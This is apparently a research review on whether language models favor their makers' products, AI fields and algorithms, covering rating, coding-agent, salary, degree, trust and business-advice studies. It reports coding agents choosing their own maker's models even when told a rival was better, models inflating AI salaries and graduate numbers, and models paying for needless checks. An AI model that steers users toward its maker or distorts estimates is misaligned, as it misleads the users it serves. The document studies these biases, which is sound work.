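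A manager reading these two ratings would probably take them as the same advice, since both fall between "slightly good" and "somewhat good". But a program that automatically bought the higher-rated product would choose the GPT-powered one about 75% of the time, because GPT-4o's small preference is so consistent.

A preference of this size matters most when the options are nearly tied. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a similar pattern with skincare brands. Chatbots always recommended the well-known brand when the products were otherwise identical, but a rival's ratings lead of less than 0.1 stars was enough to end that. Nobody has measured how much better a rival product would have to be to overcome GPT-4o's preference for GPT-powered software.

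Asking models to be neutral barely reduced their bias. In the six variants with Claude as the rival, it lowered the rate at which models favored the option aligned with their assigned identity from 66.1% to 64.9%. Only GPT-4o's ratings of the job candidate became noticeably more even. In the hiring study, telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written a résumé summary also left most of its bias in place.

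Asking for a particular kind of answer may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots whose system prompts hinted that they should recommend a sponsored flight costing roughly twice as much as the alternative. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations from ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A table makes a high price easy to see, but the hospital had no comparable figures on the safety of its two chatbots.

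### Rankings compared with benchmarks

Lehr and colleagues kept the products the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from the names. AI models do differ, so when people ask which one to use, a company's model may deserve its high rank. Dubash and Friedler (2026) tried to account for this in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank the companies' products for coding, mathematics, science and other uses, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores.

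On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. Models from all three providers showed the bias, and it was strongest in OpenAI's.

Benchmarks are an imperfect standard for this. They usually leave out price, privacy and how well a product fits with a company's other software, any of which could be a good reason to recommend it. A model's knowledge may also be out of date. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out in September 2026 with knowledge that ended in June, so without a web search it couldn't consider anything released over the summer.

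The scores can be hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model takes most of the scores for rival models from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, so the tests may have differed. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the previous version's scores also depended on the evaluator's method. Safety filters blocked some test questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators counted a blocked question as a failure, while others accepted the older model's answer.

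A flawed benchmark could easily make one company look self-promoting. It is a weaker explanation for a bias at all three companies, because a ranking that puts one company too low must put another too high. A better test, which follows the same logic as the own-model premium, would skip the benchmark and compare how OpenAI's models rank OpenAI with how Google's and Anthropic's models rank it. This check would be worth doing because the lift is only 0.2 positions.

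### Coding agents that choose a supplier

A coding agent writes and runs software for a user. When that software needs an AI model, for example to sort customer emails, the agent often decides which company's model to use. Companies charge for this use, so the agent is in effect choosing a supplier.

*The Quiet Bundling* tested whether coding agents favor their own maker's models, using Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed 25 programming tasks, five times under each condition. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's models more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.

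The researchers then told each agent that the competitor's product was faster and better documented, and backed this up with invented test results. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic 88% of the time. In one reasoning note, Claude wrote that the figures seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI. It was right, so some of its resistance may have been reasonable.

Through the API, without the instructions that come with Claude Code, the same Claude model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time when it had a free choice and 16% when it was told that OpenAI was better. Claude Code includes a description of a tool for working with Anthropic's models, and Claude cited it in its notes as a reason to choose Anthropic. As with the identity line, the preference came largely from text the company had added to the model's instructions.

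In another test, the agents had to design systems for tasks such as certifying elections or settling contract disputes, and appoint an AI model as the judge. Both agents almost always appointed their own model when they had no list to choose from. Claude Code did so 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, while the same model used through the API did so 7% of the time.

These choices matter more than a difference of a fifth of a point on a rating scale, and a user who doesn't read the code may never notice them. Using Anthropic's models in a program written with Claude Code can still be a sensible default, since the user is already an Anthropic customer. That reason is weaker when the user has said another product is better.

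### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report of the model's safety and performance results, includes a self-preference test. The test checks whether a model rates a conversation higher when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, the bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clearer bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

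The summary calls a bias of under 0.2 points marginal, while Lehr and colleagues call the bias in their studies "massive". But GPT-4o's average preference for its own side in the advice scenarios, 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, isn't much larger as a share of the scale than the bias described in the summary.

Anthropic's result also doesn't show how a model will behave when it chooses products. Opus 4.6 had almost no bias when rating conversations, but inside Claude Code the same model nearly always chose itself as judge. *The Quiet Bundling* found the same difference between choosing and rating, as neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labeled as its own company's work. A company that wants to know whether its products steer customers toward its other products needs to test the finished products, with their system prompts and tools in place.

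### One AI product over another

None of these experiments shows that models favor AI over people. The hospital's options were chatbots powered by GPT, Gemini or Claude, and did not include a nurse. The coding agents chose between AI suppliers for tasks that already called for AI. The job applicants were all people, compared with one another. Only *The Quiet Bundling* compared AI with people directly, and there both agents graded code higher when it was labeled as a human programmer's work than when it was labeled as Claude's or Codex's.

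A model's preference for its maker's products could even work against automation. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the hospital chatbot a safety rating of 4.61 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.36 if it ran on Claude. A hospital considering only the Claude-powered chatbot would therefore have received slightly more discouraging advice than one considering only the GPT-powered version. Testing whether either rating was too favorable to AI would have required the option of leaving the work to staff, and evidence of how well the staff and the chatbot each did it.

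## How often models recommend AI, checked against official records

When a student asks a chatbot an open question about what to study, the model may or may not suggest the field of AI. Trabelsi and colleagues counted how often models suggested it, and checked models' estimates of salaries and numbers of graduates against US government records.

The study first came out in January 2026. In October the researchers replaced it with a version covering 11 models, at least four of which (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) are newer than the January version. They also downloaded the government records in July, so the October figures for salaries and degrees are new.

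### Lists of five

The researchers wrote 20 questions about investments, study, careers and startups, and phrased each one five ways, for a total of 100 prompts. A typical prompt was "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Each model had to return exactly five items, strongest first, without explanations or caveats. A program marked an item as AI if it contained a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "prompt engineering".

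AI appeared in 75.18% of the 1,100 lists. Where it appeared, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first.

| Domain | Lists that included AI | Average rank when included |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Career | 61% | 1.74 |
| Startup | 99% | 1.02 |

The overall figure depends heavily on which questions were used. Two of the five investment questions were about asset classes and portfolio strategies, where the obvious answers are things like bonds and index funds. Three of the five startup questions were about ideas for software, products or online services. The program counted any phrase like "AI-powered", so an AI-powered booking system for dentists would count the same as a company that builds language models.

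Trabelsi and colleagues treat these counts only as a measure of AI's prominence, since AI may well be one of the five best things to study. The lists also weren't tailored to a particular student, and a real adviser would want to know whether the student likes programming.

The prompts' wording probably raised the numbers too. Every prompt asked about the present and asked for the top, best, leading, strongest or most promising options. The researchers cite an anonymous paper then under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), which found that both kinds of wording make models recommend AI more often. The 75% is therefore a poor guide to how often models recommend AI when someone describes their circumstances and asks for help.

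A model that lists AI first might not choose it if it had to pick one option. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories. Models gave their usual answer 89% of the time when they had to name one brand, but only 31% of the time when they first recommended several and then had to pick one. When the usual brand was on the list, it came first 60% of the time, but models picked it only 37% of the time. Asking about fields of study in the same two steps might lead models to choose AI more or less often than their lists suggest.

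### Salaries

US employers who want to hire a skilled foreign worker on an H-1B visa must report the job's title, location and pay to the Department of Labor. Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 jobs with AI titles from three years of these files and matched them with 1,002 jobs without AI titles. Matched jobs had the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level (a government grade for the skill and experience a job requires). Qwen3.6-27B, one of the tested models, sorted the titles into AI and non-AI. An expert who saw only the titles agreed with the model on 190 of 200 titles, and leaving that model out of the salary test barely changed the result.

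The models saw each job's title, occupation, industry, city and number of positions, but not the employer or the wage level. On average, they overestimated the recorded wage by 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for the matched jobs. The difference is 7.52 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.24 to 8.81.

The matched jobs could still have differed in ways that affected the estimates, such as being in different cities in the same state. The researchers therefore took 495 pairs of jobs and gave the models each job's details twice, once with its own title and once with the title of its match. Suppose a model estimates $150,000 for a job when the title is "Software Engineer" and $165,000 when it is "Machine Learning Engineer", with everything else unchanged:

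title-swap ratio = 165,000 / 150,000 = 1.10

The AI title has raised the estimate by 10%. Some of that rise might be justified, because AI jobs may pay more. If the recorded wages for this pair were $153,000 for the AI job and $150,000 for the other, the observed ratio would be 1.02. The model's ratio of 1.10 would then be about 7.8% higher than the observed ratio (1.10 / 1.02 ≈ 1.078).

In the experiment, the AI title raised estimates by 10.17%, while the recorded premium for AI jobs was 2.66%. Dividing 1.1017 by 1.0266 gives an excess of about 7.3%.

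This is good evidence that the title itself changes the estimate. But a title also describes the job, and a human recruiter might well quote a higher salary for a machine learning engineer than for another software engineer in the same city. So whether the models' response is a bias depends on whether 2.66% is the right premium.

The 2.66% is weak evidence about how much extra employers pay for AI skills, because the wage recorded in the study is the "prevailing wage", an official estimate of typical pay for an occupation in a given area. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least this much, and many pay more. The government usually sets it by occupation, area and wage level, without a separate rate for each job title. Matched jobs have the same occupation and wage level, so their prevailing wages will differ mainly when they are in different places.

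If employers really pay machine learning engineers 10% more than other software developers in the same city, the models' response to the title would be almost exactly right, but this method would still find an excess of about 7%. Using the prevailing wage as the benchmark may also explain why the models seemed to overestimate pay for ordinary jobs, since the prompt asked for the salary and the prevailing wage was closer to a legal minimum.

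The same government files list the pay each employer offered. Trabelsi and colleagues used those figures to select usable records, but not to check the models' estimates. Comparing the estimates with offered pay would be a much better test, although offered salaries leave out bonuses and company shares, which can make up a large part of pay in technology. Without that comparison, the salary result shows that models attach a premium to AI titles, but not that the premium is too large.

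### Degrees

The third experiment has a better benchmark, because it uses counts of degrees and other awards that colleges report to the US Department of Education. Trabelsi and colleagues compared artificial intelligence programs with 15 related kinds of computing program, including computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. A comparison with history or nursing could have picked up a general tendency to overrate technology, but a model that overrates all computing subjects should overestimate AI and computer science equally.

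The data covered 304 AI cases and 304 comparison cases from 2022 to 2024. Each case is one program in one year. The researchers matched the two groups on year, level of award, region, type and size of institution, and number of awards the year before. The models received a description of the program and institution, along with the previous year's number of awards, and estimated how many awards the program gave in the case's year.

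Ordinary percentage errors don't work here, because in 209 of the 608 cases no one received an award. The researchers added one to both numbers before dividing:

prediction ratio = (1 + estimated awards) / (1 + actual awards)

If a model estimates 9 awards for an AI program that gave 7, the ratio is 10/8, or 1.25, after adding 1 to each count. If it estimates 7 for a matched computer science program that also gave 7, the ratio is 1, so the relative overestimation for AI is 25%. Across the whole dataset, the relative overestimation was 28.47% (interval 12.80% to 46.32%), calculated from the logarithms of these ratios and adjusted for earlier awards. Compared with computer science alone, it was 38.94%, though only 84 cases remained.

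This makes a general preference for technology an unlikely explanation, but a preference for whatever is fashionable is harder to rule out. A separate result for cybersecurity, a popular field and the largest comparison group, would help test that, but the study doesn't give one. Another test would be to use titles such as "blockchain engineer" in the salary experiment.

Accurate forecasting of a growing field doesn't explain the result either, because the actual counts already include any growth and the models still overestimated them. One reason could be that enrollment rises years before the number of graduates does. A model could be right that many students were starting AI courses in 2023 and still overestimate how many had finished by 2024. The timing loosely fits this explanation. The models overestimated by 54% in 2024, compared with 18% in 2022 and 8% in 2023, and neither of the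 earlier figures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

New programs raise a similar problem. About 27% of the AI programs available for matching had no record from the year before, compared with 7% of the others. Keeping only programs with an earlier record halved the overestimation to 14.57%, with an interval that barely excluded zero (0.28% to 30.89%).

The errors may also have been smaller than the percentages suggest. A guess of one graduate when there were none gives a ratio of 2, the same as a guess of 19 when there were 9. Even so, the degree result is the study's best evidence of pro-AI bias, because its benchmark measures what the models had to estimate and it compares AI with the closest academic fields.

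### Differences between models

All 11 models favored AI in both numerical tests. The table shows how much more each model overestimated AI than the matched alternatives, and the share of its top-five lists that included AI.

| Model | Lists with AI | Extra salary overestimate (points) | Relative overestimate for degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
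| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |

For degrees, the results for five models (GPT, Gemini, Grok and the two Qwens) could be due to chance. The average also depends heavily on Claude and Mistral, and falls to 18.84% without them.

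How often a model recommends AI doesn't seem to be a good guide to how far off its estimates about AI will be. The rank correlation between AI's share of a model's lists and its salary result is −0.16, and the correlation with its degree result is −0.26. The salary and degree results have a correlation of 0.20 with each other. If a single tendency to favor AI lay behind all three results, all three correlations should be positive. With only 11 models, though, none of them differs reliably from zero, so a weak common cause remains possible.

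The models also answered with extended reasoning off or at its minimum, where they had that setting. A chatbot that can reason at length and look up salaries or graduation figures might make smaller errors.

### Where enthusiasm for AI might come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes of a pro-AI bias but do not test them. Public discussion and training text may link AI with growth and innovation. Companies tell their chatbots that they are AI assistants and train them to give answers people like, and this training may reward ambitious suggestions. Models' writing also ends up on the web and in the training data of later models, which could entrench the bias.

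In the word-pairing experiments, telling GPT-4o which chatbot it was had a large effect. The prompts in this study didn't tell the models which chatbot they were, and the salary prompt called the model only "a salary estimation assistant". Any influence of identity would therefore have to come from training.

Hype in the training data is a plausible explanation for why models favor AI, but much of what people write about AI is worried or hostile. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss language models in health, reviewed earlier research and concluded that public attitudes to AI are mixed and depend on context. Training on all of this wouldn't necessarily make a model favor AI. The model might instead learn from texts such as career guides and investment newsletters that AI is something people recommend.

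Parikh found this kind of learning with brands. After only the first stage of training, on general text, the open model Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The model had already learned to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known.

Later training strengthened the difference. Parikh followed three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers mostly left their choice of brand unchanged. The next stage, which used pairs of answers to train the models toward the better one, raised the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

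The pairs contained almost no examples of those brands. A search for requests for brand advice among the 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3 found only three in which the better answer named the recommended brand. The models seem to have learned a more general idea of what a good recommendation looks like. That idea may have come from other language models, which supplied or rated the better answers. Tulu's choices moved 8 points toward the brands recommended by GPT-4o, which rated its training data, although Parikh had to use a later release than the one that rated the data.

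General text could similarly make AI a candidate field, with later training moving it to the top. But the brand results are an imperfect precedent, because training moved models away from the most famous brand and toward specialist ones, and AI is hardly a specialist choice among fields to study. Asking the same open models the questions about study and careers after each training stage would show when the preference for AI appears. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* deals with the origins of the recommendations, but Trabelsi and colleagues leave the origins of the salary and degree errors to future work.

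*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what models read about AI shapes how they behave, and cites evidence that models tend to return to habits from their first stage of training. If an attachment to AI forms that early, later corrections might not fully remove it.

### Attitudes to advanced AI

Models also gave more positive answers about AI than people did in one survey. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) asked seven models and three groups of people 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and apply knowledge across many domains as people do. The questions covered excitement, trust, jobs and the chance of AGI dominating humanity. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. The lowest-scoring model, Google's Bard, averaged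 3.32, above the highest human group's 3.09.

The researchers tested the models over the New Year of 2024, so all seven are now old. The human groups were also small, with 134, 132 and 71 people. Most respondents came from Serbia, and the first two groups came from university networks. The third came from an international community of futurists, who scored only 3.09 even though they might have been expected to favor AGI.

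Other surveys show that the comparison depends on which people are asked. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. But worldwide, 59% of respondents in 2025 said that AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), respondents averaged 56.7 on a scale from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits). Converted to that scale, the scores from Bojić and colleagues are about 69 for the models and 49 for the people. The questions differ, but the models would probably rate AI more favorably than the British respondents too, by a smaller margin.

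Language models might look less unusual compared with AI experts. The Next Web (2026) cites an earlier Pew survey in which 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts write much of the detailed text about AI, so models could have picked up their optimism. The experts' optimism may reflect better knowledge, a professional interest in AI, or both.

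Bojić and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies could shape models' opinions to suit their own interests, though Bojić says the study didn't demonstrate deliberate manipulation. In the published scores, commercial models were not more favorable to AGI than open ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard averaged 3.74, while the freely downloadable Mistral, Mixtral and Llama models averaged 3.86. In a later article, *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić does recall a student noticing that the commercial models seemed more favorable.

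### Recommending AI and letting AI decide

None of the 100 prompts about investments, study, careers and startups asked whether an AI system should make a decision. A student who follows the advice might become a machine learning engineer, and an investor might buy shares in a chipmaker, but neither would be handing a decision to an AI system. The startup ideas are more relevant, but a one-line suggestion such as "AI-powered lending tool" doesn't show whether the tool would assist loan officers or replace them.

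The numerical errors could even discourage automation. If a bank asks a chatbot how much it would cost to hire a team to automate its lending, an overestimate of AI salaries makes the project look more expensive. A student who hears that AI programs produce more graduates than they do may worry about competition and choose another subject. To test whether models favor handing decisions to AI, researchers have to include the option of leaving the decision with a person, as some studies of business advice and of trust in algorithms do.

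## Choosing between human experts and algorithms, and between automation and augmentation

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided betting on it, even though it was the better bet. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a qualified person with various tasks, and people trusted the person more on 77% of them. Bo and colleagues adapted both experiments for language models in mid-2024 and repeated them on newer models in January 2026.

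The two experiments correspond to different uses of a chatbot. A manager who asks whether to replace staff with software gets something like the model's stated opinion of each. A medical system must choose whether to follow a doctor or a diagnostic program, and it may have the track records of both.

### Stated trust

The eight models tested in 2024 were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and small and large versions of both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on a scale of 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, 100 times per task. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music, and each had a suitable expert, such as a pilot for flying a plane.

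All eight models rated the expert higher than the algorithm on average. The gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B, and five of the models favored the expert on every task. The gap averaged 21.16 points for smaller models and 15.68 for larger ones. It tended to be widest on the tasks where people had distrusted algorithms most, so the models may have learned this preference from human writing.

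The wording of the question favored the expert, because a cardiologist is by definition qualified and "an algorithm" may not be. When Bo and colleagues described the algorithm as an expert too, such as an "autonomous driving algorithm", the gap shrank, but every model still favored the human. When they called it an "LLM agent", the gap grew, which means that in 2024 the models rated systems like themselves lower than algorithms in general.

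### Bets on a track record

In the second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, then bet $100 on which would get the next one right. The tasks were predicting heart disease, reoffending, student performance, air traffic, film ratings and romantic matches. The expert was 90% accurate and the algorithm 50% accurate in half the trials, and these figures were swapped in the rest.

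Bo and colleagues print one trial from the heart disease task, in which each source predicts whether a patient has the disease:

| Patient | Algorithm | Cardiologist | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | No | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
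| 10 | No | No | No |

The algorithm is right about nine patients and the cardiologist about six, one more than the design intended. Their records differ only on patients 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and the algorithm is right about four of those five. The model correctly bet on the algorithm. The cardiologist had the better record in the other half of the trials, so a model that went only by the record would bet on each source half the time.

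Instead, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time for student performance and 69.6% for reoffending. Even for heart disease, where the preference was smallest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and made no choice in the rest. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly better at identifying the stronger source when it was the algorithm, and the reverse was true in only three. When both sources were algorithms, named A and B, the models had no consistent preference, so the labels "cardiologist" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

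Ten predictions is a small sample, but a model that starts with no view, treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, should be about 97% sure that a source with nine correct predictions is more accurate than one with five. A model might reasonably bring some prior knowledge to the bet, but betting against that record would require very strong reasons to trust algorithms, which the label alone doesn't provide.

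Larger models did much better than smaller ones. GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the stronger source, whether human or algorithm, while Llama 3.1 8B bet more or less at random. This suggests that the label matters most when a model can't work out the answer. The prompt asked for an immediate choice in a fixed format, with no room to count correct predictions, so a model that couldn't compare the columns without writing out a count had little to go on except their labels.

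### The January 2026 rerun

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The new models were much better at betting on the stronger source. The table converts the published regression results into a model's chance of doing so in a typical task.

| Models | When the human was stronger | When the algorithm was stronger |
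|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2026, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026, larger | 96% | Over 99% |

The models probably still lean toward the algorithm, but this now affects few bets. The estimated odds of a correct bet were about 4 times higher when the algorithm was the stronger source, compared with almost 8 times in 2024. The new figure falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

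The test may also have become too easy. A 90% record is so much better than a 50% record that a capable model can choose between them almost without using the label. The preference could matter more when the records are close, such as 80% against 75%. That is closer to the choice many managers face, but Bo and colleagues didn't test any close comparisons.

The models' stated trust changed direction. The average gap between their ratings of the expert and the algorithm was close to zero, and only GPT-5 showed a significant difference, in favor of the algorithm. However, all six models rated the algorithm higher significantly more than half the time. These results are compatible. For example, a model that rated the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the expert 10 points higher on the other nine would have an average gap of zero, even though it rated the algorithm higher on two thirds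 of the tasks. Experts still tended to receive higher ratings on subjective tasks.

In 2024, the models rated experts higher than algorithms but mostly bet on algorithms. In 2026, they favored algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and a more favorable public view of AI in the training data could explain the change, but they didn't test either explanation.

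The new ratings aren't necessarily biased, since algorithms may be better at many of these tasks. The newer models were almost always right on the bets, which had a correct answer. The rerun kept the word "algorithm", so it can't show whether newer models would rate a language model above a human expert.

### Expert, friend or machine

Other experiments suggest that models respond more to the word "expert" than to whether the source is human. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models (Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) yes-or-no questions about reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics, and told them how others had supposedly answered. Those answers were right half the time, regardless of who was said to have given them.

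When nine experts had given the wrong answer to a reading question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models had given it. Nine friends of the user had about as much influence as nine language models.

Bajaj and Tiganj then gave the models conflicting advice from one person and one language model. The models seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did change it on reading questions, they moved toward a human expert 91% of the time but toward a friend only 40% of the time. The same pattern held for reasoning and ethics questions. Following experts is sensible if nothing else is known about the sources, and the models had no way to learn that these experts were no better than chance.

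This could affect advice about automation. A manager might describe the alternative to an AI system as "my staff" or as "underwriters with twenty years' experience". If models react to credentials in this way, the second description would make their advice more favorable to the staff, even if both descriptions refer to the same people.

When the person has no credentials, there is weak evidence of a lean toward the machine. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave GPT-4 two numerical predictions, along with each source's error in the previous round, and asked it for a final prediction. They measured how much weight each source received by how close the final figure was to it:

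weight on human = |algorithm's prediction − final prediction| / (|human's prediction − final prediction| + |algorithm's prediction − final prediction|)

If the human predicts 60, the algorithm 80 and GPT-4 settles on 75, the human's weight is 5/20, or 25%.

Labeling a source human reduced the weight GPT-4 gave it by 1.5 percentage points when both sources had large errors, and by 1.2 points when both had small ones. Labeling it a machine learning algorithm made no clear difference. These effects are very small, though the paper describes them as a systematic discounting of human advice. In the paper's regression, each extra unit of error reduced a human's weight by 0.289 points and an algorithm's by 0.301, which doesn't support its claim that GPT-4 penalized human errors more severely. GPT-4 seems to have applied a small fixed penalty to sources labeled human, regardless of their accuracy.

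The newest models can be too cautious about relying on others. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated projects with unreliable partners. At each of three steps, a model could rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over, and the best choice was the one with the lowest expected cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 96.9% of the projects, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

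The models often paid for tests that cost more than they saved. In one project, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 projects where the best first step was to test nothing. An advisor with this habit would recommend more supervision of an AI system than it needs, which would slow delegation. However, the study didn't compare human partners with AI partners, so it can't show whether models would test one more than the other.

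### Augmentation over automation

In *Harvard Business Review*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) described the best-known test of language models' business advice, under the title *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*. The test made models choose between opposing business strategies. One of the seven choices was between augmentation and automation, which they describe as replacing human labor with technology. The models tended to prefer augmentation.

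They tested ChatGPT, GPT-5 through its API, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral 50 times each. The models consistently preferred augmentation to automation. They also mostly preferred long-term performance to short-term results, and offering something distinctive to competing on cost.

The researchers then tried to change GPT-5's answers. In more than 15,000 trials, they reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. None of these changes shifted the preference for augmentation by more than 2%. Most of the other preferences moved by about 22%, mainly because of the order of the options.

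Another 15,000 trials varied the type of company (startups, banks, hospitals and nonprofits, among others) and the amount of detail about it. Across all seven choices, context changed the share of typical answers by an average of 11%, sometimes up and sometimes down. The article gives no separate figure for augmentation.

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the results to managerial fashion. People write favorably about augmentation and collaboration in books, news and social media, while automation and cost-cutting sound harsh. A model trained on this text would tend to repeat whatever sounds best. This explanation is plausible and fits the weak effect of context, but the experiments didn't test it. Companies also train their chatbots to give answers people like, which could produce the same preference.

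The result is good evidence against the simplest worry, that a chatbot will recommend replacing people whenever a manager asks. It is much weaker evidence about what the chatbot would say about a particular plan. The article describes automation as a way to achieve "maximum operational throughput" and augmentation as a way to "amplify and extend" people's skills. If the prompts used similar language, the models could have been choosing the more attractive description.

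The changes to the prompt could not have ruled this out, because every version offered the same two strategies. A better test would describe what each plan does without naming it. For example, a bank could choose between a plan in which software approves or refuses each loan and one in which software summarizes the application and a loan officer decides. If models still chose the second plan, they would be favoring the human decision itself. The test should also include a version in which the first plan sounds humane and the second sounds like surveillance of the staff.

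Augmentation also increases the use of AI. A bank that follows the models' advice still buys the software, trains its staff to use it and connects it to its loan files. Romasanta and colleagues gave the models no option to do without AI, so a model that favored AI in every form could still have picked augmentation every time. The result is therefore evidence against a bias toward replacing people, but not against a bias toward AI in general.

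When the models didn't have to choose, GPT-5's advice was less clear. ChatGPT often recommended pursuing both of two opposing strategies, which Romasanta and colleagues call the "hybrid trap". For automation, a mixture can be sensible, since a bank could automate small loans and leave large ones to its officers. But a manager told to do both still has to decide which loan decisions to move from officers to software.

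### Whether augmentation is the right answer

A constant preference for augmentation could itself be a bias. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why a person with AI assistance can do worse than the AI alone. The cause is "correlation neglect", which means treating the AI's advice as new evidence even when it rests on information the person already has. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on a scan, and a program then flags the same shadow. The radiologist may count this as a second reason to suspect cancer, though both judgments rest on the same part of the image.

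In the paper's model, an AI with enough ability makes better decisions alone than the person does, with or without its help. If the person and the AI have mostly the same information, the ability the AI needs is no higher than the person's own. If their information overlaps moderately, the AI must be noticeably better than the person before automation is the best choice, because until then its advice improves the person's decisions.

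The proof covers only the quality of decisions, not accountability, appeals or other reasons to keep a person in charge. Still, it means that advice should depend on how good the AI is and what the person knows that the AI doesn't. An advisor that gives the same answer to a hospital and a construction company probably hasn't taken either factor into account. Models that always recommend augmentation could be giving bad advice where automation would serve customers better, and this error would slow the transfer of decisions to machines.

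### AI-assisted or human-only

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include the option that the strategy study left out. They asked ten models whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring finds top candidates better than human-only hiring, and whether they agreed with the opposite claim. They asked in 12 languages, 30 times for each claim, and converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongest support for human-only hiring) to 2 (strongest support for AI-assisted hiring).

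All ten models leaned toward AI-assisted hiring, with scores from 0.29 to 1.04. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.90. Several models leaned this way mainly because they rejected the claim that human-only hiring was better. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was almost neutral on whether AI-assisted hiring was better (0.07) but firmly rejected the claim that human-only hiring was (1.00). If it had been asked about only one of these claims, it could have looked either indifferent to AI or strongly in favor of it, depending on the claim.

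The same models also favored remote work, a four-day week, and the view that a career gap doesn't affect later performance, so their lean wasn't specific to AI. Guey and colleagues say that AI-assisted hiring produced their strongest result, but their published scores average 0.73 for that topic and 0.84 for career gaps. This pattern fits Romasanta and colleagues' idea that models repeat fashionable opinions about work. It could also fit the enthusiasm behind the career and investment lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected.

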